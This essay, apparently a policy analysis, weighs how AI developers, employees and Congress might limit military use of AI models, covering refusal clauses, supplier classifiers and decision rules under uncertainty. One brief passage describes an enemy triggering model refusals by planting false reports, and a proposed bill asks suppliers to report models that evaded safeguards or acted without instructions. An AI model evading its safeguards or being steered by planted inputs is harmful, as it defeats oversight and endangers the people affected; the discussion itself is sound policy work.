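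An enemy who learned what makes a model refuse could also trigger refusals, for instance by planting reports that a missile base is a hospital. Officers can question a soldier who disobeys, and a court-martial can decide who was right, but nobody can do that with a model, whose explanation of its refusal may not be accurate.

The Pentagon has tried to reduce refusals by contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document the government released in The Intercept's lawsuit. It is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, numbered P00003, and in it the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

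OpenAI denies that it agreed to the clause. Its spokesperson said that the document seemed to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. It is unclear whether the clause took effect, but by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed it.

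"Minimal refusal rates" is a poor standard, at least in the contract's unredacted text, because it counts justified refusals against the model as well as mistaken ones. In the example above, the Pentagon could remove almost all the refusals by training the model never to refuse, and the overall rate would barely reflect the loss of the one justified refusal. A better contract would set separate targets for how often the model wrongly refuses lawful orders and how often it obeys plainly unlawful ones, and the Pentagon and the supplier could test both before deployment. Trump's June order calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which suggests that the administration cares mainly about wrongful refusals.

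Refusals also fail when a model's inputs don't show what it is helping with. An official could ask one model to match names to addresses, another to summarize social media posts, and a third to sort the results, and none of the requests would look like political surveillance. A model that helped choose the school in Minab as a target would have been given a record that listed it as a military site. Training a model to refuse is more likely to work when the request itself reveals the abuse, as with an order to list protest organizers for arrest.

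A developer can remove a trained refusal by retraining the model, and the government may be able to compel the developer to do so. If the model is open-weight, the Pentagon can retrain it itself. Retraining may not be necessary, because military users now have several models to choose from, and an officer can try Grok if ChatGPT refuses a request. One developer's refusals therefore have the same weakness as one firm's refusal to sell, which is that the military can use another supplier. If every leading developer trained its models to refuse the same requests, the officer would have to use a weaker model.

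### The supplier's staff and software

OpenAI says it does not rely on the contract alone. Under its agreement, the model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI operates a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, which are programs that check the model's use for forbidden activity. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

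If that is true, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic could. But running a model in the cloud does not by itself let its developer see anything. Claude also ran on cloud providers' classified systems, and Anthropic could not read the prompts. The important details are who receives the classifiers' alerts and whether that person may act on them, and OpenAI has published neither.

The cloud restriction also does less to prevent autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in a data center can steer a drone over a radio link, just as a human pilot does. Jamming the signal would make this harder, so the restriction has some value, but it does not make autonomous weapons impossible. Astral Codex Ten's legal expert also doubted that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive operations.

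It is also unclear whether the safety stack may block a use that is lawful but crosses a red line. If it may, it could be the strongest limit any supplier has, because it would stop the use instead of only giving OpenAI grounds to complain. But Hegseth's policy is that suppliers should add no limits beyond the law. OpenAI claims "full control" over the safety stack on its page but quotes no clause that guarantees it. Under the June memorandum on changes to models that troops depend on, OpenAI might also need the Pentagon's permission to make a classifier block more of the Pentagon's uses.

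A supplier's staff on site can notice things that a classifier misses, such as why an office wants a list of names. But they would be few compared with the military users, and secrecy law would stop them from telling the public. They could go to the inspector general or a congressional committee, at some risk to their careers. Asking how the military used a model is also risky for the company, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon took an employee's question about the Maduro raid as a threat. A supplier that cannot read the prompts has few other ways to learn about a breach.

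No public record shows a supplier's classifier or employee stopping military misuse. Some cases may be secret, and OpenAI's arrangement is less than a year old. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, expects "layers of opacity" to make it very hard to understand what military AI does in war.

### Limits that Congress could set

A statute avoids several of these weaknesses. The Pentagon cannot negotiate it away or escape it by changing suppliers. It would also apply to open-weight and government-built models, so it is the only one of these limits that would still apply if the whole industry refused to work with the military.

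The most detailed proposal is in the Senate's version of the defense policy bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene and shut them down. The systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would make it easier to find out what went wrong after a strike like the one in Minab. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

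These rules would still leave the Pentagon a lot of freedom. The bill urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology and keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it adds detail about what systems must allow. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, so it would do least about the danger that Anthropic's first limit addressed. It would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still waive weapons reviews, because the bill does not address the existing waiver process.

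The House version is much looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

Neither version appears to have become law. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that a motion to take up the Senate bill failed on July 14 by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The dispute was over issues other than AI. Democrats objected to the war in Iran, and House Republicans attached a voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). In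 late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add AI limits to the bill, which suggests it had not passed by then. Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, often in December, so some of these provisions may soon become law, but negotiators could still weaken or drop them.

Some weaker duties are already in force. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons and give its reasons in an unclassified notice. The act also requires a standard assessment of the AI models the Pentagon uses, but the first assessments are not due until January 2028. They need not cover systems with fewer than 500 users a year, and a secret program to profile political opponents could easily have fewer users than that.

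Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a bill that would require suppliers to report on their AI models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would generally cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and whether the models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to report serious security incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and dangerous flaws or worrying behavior within seven days of learning that the problem was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

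Such reports could help the Pentagon avoid an unreliable model or catch a developer that had tampered with one. They would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because suppliers would be giving the information to the Pentagon. To expose misuse, a law would have to get information out of the Pentagon, for example by requiring it to give Congress records of how it used a model, or by letting a supplier's cleared employees report a suspected breach directly to the armed services committees.

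## Choosing when both courses could end in disaster

Limits set by suppliers can prevent some misuse. An industry-wide refusal might prevent more, but it could also make a war more likely. This is two-sided uncertainty, which means not knowing which of two opposed choices carries the greater risk of disaster. Companies, their staff and Congress still have to choose, because delay leaves the military's current terms in place. They can't calculate the missing probabilities, but they can work out which ones matter most.

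### When refusal breaks even

Suppose that a refusal either deprives the military of frontier AI or fails completely, because a substitute takes over. Four quantities then decide whether it reduces the risk of disaster over, say, the next ten years:

- *h* is the chance that refusal truly deprives the military.
- *m* is the risk of catastrophic misuse that this avoids.
- *d* is the risk of a major war that this adds.
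- *r* is the misuse risk that a careless substitute adds if the refusal fails.

If a war and catastrophic misuse would be equally bad, refusal helps when

*h*(*m* − *d*) > (1 − *h*)*r*.

In an invented example, *m* is 2 percentage points, *d* is 1 point and *r* is half a point. A refusal that works cuts the total risk by 1 point, and one that fails adds half a point. Refusal therefore lowers the risk on average only if *h*, the chance that it works, is above 1/3.

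*h* is lower than the chance that all the companies refuse, because the Pentagon might still find a good substitute. If there is a 66% chance that all four companies refuse, as in the earlier example, and the military is left without a good substitute in half of those cases, *h* is 0.33, almost exactly the break-even point. If one company is nearly certain to sell, *h* is close to zero and refusal does harm.

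A single firm that refuses while its competitors sell also has an *h* of about zero. Both *m* and *d* then drop out, and all that matters is whether the replacement is more careful or less. When Anthropic left, that depended on which model each office chose instead. If the replacement is more careful, *r* is negative, and even a failed refusal reduces the risk a little.

If *d* is at least as large as *m* and the substitute is no more careful than the firm it replaces, refusal never helps, however likely it is to work. In this example, refusal also never helps if a war counts as twice as bad as misuse, because the added war risk then cancels the whole benefit. The table shows the reduction in risk from refusal, in percentage points, with war risk weighted by how bad a war would be. Negative numbers mean refusal makes things worse.

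| Chance that refusal works | War as bad as misuse | War 1.5 times as bad | War twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two people can therefore agree about how the companies would behave and still disagree about refusal, because one fears war more than dictatorship. They might also disagree about whether *d* is positive. If an American lead frightens a rival into arming or attacking, as in Jervis's spiral model, a refusal could make war less likely.

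The all-or-nothing assumption makes refusal look better than it is. A military that fell six months behind would lose only part of its ability to deter an attack and only part of its ability to misuse AI. If both effects are a tenth as large, *m* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1, but a careless substitute still adds half a point. Refusal would then have to work 83% of the time to break even.

### Adding limits to the model

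Suppose a supplier asks for limits that would remove a quarter of *m* without weakening deterrence. The Pentagon accepts them with probability *k*. Otherwise it turns to the careless substitute. With the same invented numbers, the gain in percentage points is

0.5*k* − 0.5(1 − *k*) = *k* − 0.5.

Asking for limits gains the supplier half a point if the Pentagon is certain to accept them and nothing if the chance of acceptance is one half. Below one half, asking does more harm than good. Refusal gains 1.5*h* − 0.5, where *h* is the chance that it works, so limits are better whenever *k*, the chance that the Pentagon accepts them, is more than 1.5 times *h*. If the Pentagon were certain to accept limits, refusal would need a more than two-thirds chance of working to be the better choice. Someone who considers war twice as bad as misuse would judge these limits as favorably as before, because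 they add no risk of war.

A quarter may be too high, since some breaches could go unnoticed. A clause that mostly repeats the law would remove much less. If the limits removed a tenth of *m*, they would be worth asking for only if *k* were above 0.71.

For a supplier acting alone, *k* has probably been low since Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms in January 2026, though OpenAI obtained some of its own wording. It would be higher if all the leading developers wanted the same limits. If the Pentagon rejected those limits anyway, the whole industry would be refusing and the first formula would apply.

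### Choosing without probabilities

All of this assumes that someone can estimate *h*, *k* and the rest. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers what to do when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921.

Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, points out that a range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing more. In the same way, a person who is sure that *h* is below one third can reject refusal in the first example. But someone who thinks *h* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 can't decide from the range alone. Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat every value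 as equally likely, because a lack of evidence about the probabilities is no reason to think they are equal.

Other rules need only the outcomes. Suppose the leading developers could act together, and that these invented losses describe how each choice would turn out:

| Industry's choice | Loss if a rival attacks | Loss if the military misuses AI | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 10 | 90 |
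| Supply without limits | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Supply with limits | 25 | 45 | 35 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst losses are 100, 80 and 45, so the industry should supply with limits.

The minimax regret rule is to pick the choice whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is how much greater a choice's loss is than the smallest loss possible in the same case. That smallest loss is 10 both if a rival attacks and if the military misuses AI. Refusal has a regret of 90 if a rival attacks, and supplying without limits has a regret of 70 if the military misuses AI. Supplying with limits has a regret of 15 in the first case and 35 in the second, so it is again the best choice under this rule.

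Maximin and minimax regret can favor different choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The lake's death scores −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink there scores −5. The worst result of treating the lake is −17, when it dies anyway, and the worst result of leaving it alone is −12, so maximin favors leaving it alone. But treating the lake for nothing has a regret of 5, while letting it die when treatment would have saved it has a regret of 7, so minimax regret favors treatment. The rules differ because only minimax regret accounts for the benefits lost through caution.

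### Two weaknesses of minimax regret

Minimax regret tends to favor the middle option even when that option is poor. Suppose the limits worked badly, so that supplying with limits led to a loss of 60 in either disaster. The greatest regret for that choice would be 50, still the lowest in the table. But whatever the probability that the disaster would be an attack rather than misuse, one of the other choices would have a lower average loss: refusal if an attack was unlikely, and supplying without limits if it was likely. So even a rough estimate of that probability would be more useful than the rule. With the original losses, supplying with limits has the lowest average loss when the probability of an attack is between about 32% and 70%.

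The result also depends on which options are available, including ones the developers would reject. Suppose they could offer defensive work only, such as finding flaws in military networks, with a loss of 50 if a rival attacks and 20 if the military misuses AI. This option has a greatest regret of 40, so they would still choose to supply with limits, which has a greatest regret of 35. Now suppose Congress makes it illegal to supply without limits, which they would have rejected anyway. The smallest possible loss in an attack rises from 10 to 25, so the greatest regret of defensive work falls from 40 to 25. The greatest regret of supplying with limits stays at 35, so the developers would now choose defensive work.

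*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that this problem is general. Any option that is best in one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds another option with the right costs. Someone who wanted a board to refuse could therefore get that result by adding an option nobody meant to take. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) gives a numerical example in which a new, riskier option reverses the ranking of two others. It notes that this reversal cannot happen when people maximize expected value or use maximin.

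The best protection is to list only options the chooser has. Google's board can decide whether Google refuses, but not whether the whole industry does. If Google refused alone, a competitor would take its place, so the losses would be close to those of supplying without limits.

The minimax regret rule also assumes that people eventually learn what they should have done. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* extends the rule to cases where they may not. Military AI fits this description well. A secret surveillance program may never come to light, and if China attacked Taiwan after a developer refused to work with the military, nobody could be sure that better American AI would have prevented it. Executives might still be blamed, so a board trying to minimize public regret could end up minimizing visible failures instead of the worst ones.

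### Why "better safe than sorry" does not settle it

People who fear misuse may think precaution means refusing to work with the military, while those who fear war may think it means supplying the military with AI. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this is a general problem. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulating anything that might do serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. But regulation can also do harm. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, and long drug trials protect some patients but delay effective treatment for others.

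In one of Sunstein's examples, naval exercises may injure marine mammals, but suspending the exercises might leave the Navy less prepared. Taken literally, the precautionary principle forbids both holding the exercises and suspending them. By the same reasoning, it forbids AI developers from either supplying the Pentagon or refusing to.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and ignore others, often favoring those that come to mind most easily. Both sides of this debate can make that mistake. Someone who has just read about the school in Minab will think of misuse first, and someone who studies Taiwan will think of an invasion.

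The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006. He would follow maximin only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

He illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, you should take the second, because you give up little and can't be shot. Gardiner's principle avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes because it applies only when the cautious option has an acceptable worst case.

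Refusal by the whole industry fails that test, since its worst case is a lost war. For climate policy, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares spending money on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary with doing nothing and suffering a runaway catastrophe. Wasted money is clearly the lesser evil there, but it isn't clear whether losing a war is better or worse than living under a dictatorship.

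Gardiner's conditions fit some narrow limits much better. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would prevent a terrible outcome without weakening defense much, and so would a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is a harder case, because such weapons might one day be the only defense against a swarm of drones.

Sunstein accepts much of this in a 2024 essay. He asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much the chooser loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and the other's from −6 to 15. Avoiding the slightly worse worst case may not justify giving up the better prospect, but it may if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. People can often answer these questions roughly even when they can't estimate probabilities.

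A chooser can also give the worst case extra weight while still considering other outcomes. In the table of losses, supplying without limits is best for someone who gives the worst outcome less than 30% of the weight and the best outcome the rest. Above 30%, limits are best. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a wish to avoid risk justifies such reasoning better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. If so, a board could reasonably keep giving extra weight to disasters even after it got better estimates of the probabilities.

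### Which choice is easier to reverse?

If nobody knows which course is worse, it makes sense to prefer one that can be undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the decision to develop a wilderness. It finds that people who expect to learn more about the consequences have an extra reason to postpone a step they can't take back.

Suppose that building in a valley will turn out to be worth either 30 or −20, with equal chances. Building now is worth 5 on average. If the owner can wait a year at a cost of 3 and find out which it is, they will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 30 − 3 = 12 on average. Waiting can therefore be better even when building looks worthwhile today. Economists call the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible step "quasi-option value".

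Refusal is easier to reverse than supply, at least for the technology itself, because a developer can start deliveries later but can't recall the copies it has delivered. If a model were used to compile files on every protester in the country, those files would also remain after the model was retired.

But the OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible. A developer can end its refusal, but that won't undo a war that started in the meantime. A single firm may also find refusal hard to reverse in practice, because security vetting is slow and a company that returns after several years has to negotiate with a military that has learned to do without it.

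The argument for waiting also depends on how developers get information. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they went ahead with it. A developer would hear some news about military AI in any case, such as court rulings, new laws and the results of the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab. But it might have to supply a model to find out whether the Pentagon respects a particular limit on its use. In that case, a company could learn more from a short contract for low-risk work than from staying away, if the contract included a right to see how the military used the model.

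### Cluelessness

The consequences may be too hard to foresee to guide the choice. In *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of this worry. In the first, helping an old woman across the road might, through a chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century. But not helping her might do the same, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. Greaves thinks such possibilities cancel out, so we can ignore them.

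In her harder cases, we have specific reasons to think one act will have better distant effects, different reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is a government's decision about going to war. Refusing to supply the military has the same structure. The arguments about a coup and about deterrence concern different mechanisms, so we can't assume they cancel out.

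Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose *h* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 in the break-even example. Refusal is worse than supplying without limits at the low end of the range and better at the high end. She considers three rules for such cases:

- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every estimate in the range. Both refusing and supplying are then permissible, and the choice between them is arbitrary.
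- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no other act is better on any of the estimates. Neither refusing nor supplying passes, so the developers do wrong whatever they do.
- On the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. Greaves finds that this best captures the discomfort people feel.

A third option, supplying with the limits described earlier, can end the deadlock. If the Pentagon were certain to accept those limits, this option would gain half a point for every value of *h*. Refusal gains at most 0.4 points in this range, and supplying without limits gains nothing. Limits would then be the best choice on every estimate and under all three rules. The deadlock returns if *k* is uncertain too, since limits do harm when *k* is below one half. In this example, then, finding out what terms the Pentagon would accept would help more than continuing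 to argue about *h*.

Greaves is not sure that cluelessness matters as much as it seems to. People choose careers and decide whether to have children under the same conditions, and most do so without feeling paralyzed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between the two kinds of case and argues that the problem is more serious than she thinks. Either way, cluelessness doesn't support refusal in particular, because it applies equally to supplying the military and to leaving an existing contract alone.

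### Rules that forbid taking part whatever the odds

Some people would decide without weighing probabilities. For example, a person who accepts Forge's rule against providing the means to unjustified harm can refuse weapons work without estimating the chance of war, because the rule applies to their own actions and not to what others do afterwards.

The philosopher Simon Caney applies similar reasoning to climate change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that if one course might plausibly violate human rights and another would not, we must take the second, however unlikely the violations are. He adds that taking the risk is especially wrong when other people bear it. This applies well to targeting, because American companies earn the revenue while people in places like Minab suffer from the mistakes.

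His main argument is harder to apply because it requires a course that endangers nobody's rights. Refusal could also endanger rights, by allowing an invasion that better AI would have deterred. A defender of refusal can answer that the invader, not the developer, would be responsible for violating those rights. That answer is more convincing from an engineer than from a senator, whose job includes protecting people from invaders.

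Absolute rules also require some judgment about probability. Almost any work might help somebody commit a crime, so supporters of an absolute rule against contributing to wrongdoing have to say how likely a contribution must be before the rule applies.

### What a company board could do

A board controls one company, so in the break-even model its *h* is close to zero unless its competitors also refuse. It should spend less time on whether the military ought to have AI, which it can't decide, and more on who would replace the company and what limits the Pentagon would accept. It can investigate the first by comparing its AI model with competitors' in published tests, and the second by negotiating. If every competitor has refused and the board still thinks supplying is safe, it should remember the unilateralist's curse and ask what the others know.

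It should also decide early which terms it would reject. Anthropic had about a day left to respond when Grantham-Philips (2026) described the government's options on February 26 in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Directors who have never discussed their limits are unlikely to think clearly under that kind of pressure.

A conditional commitment can help. Suppose the other leading developers will all refuse with probability 0.3, and that a complete refusal would deprive the military 80% of the time. With the earlier invented values, a complete refusal would cut the risk by 0.7 points, while refusing alone would add half a point. A firm that refuses regardless makes things slightly worse on average:

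0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.14.

A firm that refuses only if all the others do gains 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 points. This calculation leaves out any influence the firm has on the others. A public refusal could persuade them to follow, and if it raised their chance of refusing above about 42%, refusing first would do more good than harm.

If every firm waits for the others to refuse military work first, none will. Identical pledges that take effect only once all the firms have signed would solve this, but competitors who made them would risk an antitrust case. A board could more safely tie its commitment to events outside the industry. For example, it could announce that it will not renew its military contract if a court or an inspector general finds that the military used AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It could also promise to offer network defense at once if a rival country attacks the United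 States or an ally.

The company has to be able to observe whether the condition is met. "We will leave if the military misuses our model" is nearly worthless if the company can't see the prompts. The commitment should also name the response and the person who decides whether the condition is met. Withdrawing support in the middle of an operation could endanger soldiers and would confirm Michael's worst fears, so it would be better for the company to withhold its next model or decline to renew its contract.

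A company can abandon even a clear commitment, as Google did with its promise not to build AI for weapons. A company could make its promise harder to abandon by writing the condition into its contracts or giving an independent body the power to enforce it. But the Pentagon might reject such a contract, and if the condition depends on an official finding, officials have a reason not to issue that finding.

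### What an employee could do

An engineer has even less effect on *h* than a company does, and usually little on *r*, because another engineer will do the work. The break-even model is therefore almost no help in deciding whether an engineer without rare skills should stay, so the engineer's own moral commitments can reasonably count for more, as Williams thought George the chemist's did.

An employee who asks to move to another project can usually change their mind later, while one who resigns may not get the job back and loses any influence they had. Because a transfer is easier to reverse, it makes sense to ask for one first. But people who stay also get used to what the company does, and each small change in its policy may seem too minor to resign over.

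They could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as the removal of a published limit or an assignment to targeting work. Telling a friend would help, because the friend could remind them when one of these conditions is met. An employee without a security clearance can check these conditions because they depend on what the company does openly.

Employees can also make their commitments depend on one another more easily than companies can. Suppose 500 researchers at several companies each promise to stop military work once all 500 have signed. Nobody would have to take the risk alone, and the companies would lose many skilled people at once if the pledge took effect. The physicists' pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative had no such condition. The threshold would have to be high enough to affect the companies but low enough to reach, and an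 employer might punish the organizers before anyone else had signed.

### What a legislator could do

A member of Congress can try to change *h*, *m*, *d* and *r*. A legal limit binds every supplier, so it avoids the risk that makes limits unattractive to a single supplier. In the break-even example, a law that removed a quarter of the misuse risk would gain half a point, or less if nobody enforced it.

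Congress could also reduce the harm a refusal would do by paying for better network defenses or a government-built model. But if the government had a good model of its own, a refusal would deprive the military of less and so do less to prevent misuse.

Some measures help regardless of which danger is greater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "dual purpose" policies and gives the example of climate measures that also clean up the local environment. Requiring a record of why a system chose each target would make abuse easier to prove and help commanders find errors that waste missiles. Legislators who disagree about whether war or misuse is the greater danger could all vote for it.

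Laws can contain conditions too. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. Congress could add a test to a rule like that, forbidding a class of autonomous weapon until independent testers find that it makes no more mistakes than trained soldiers doing the same task. The permission could expire after two years unless the weapon passes again. This would answer the complaint that Anthropic never said what would make such weapons acceptable, and it would account for rapid improvement in the models.

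Such a law would need someone other than the defense secretary to certify the results, or the secretary could waive the condition whenever it became inconvenient. It would also need an emergency exception, with a short time limit and a report to Congress, because a rival might attack before the tests were finished.
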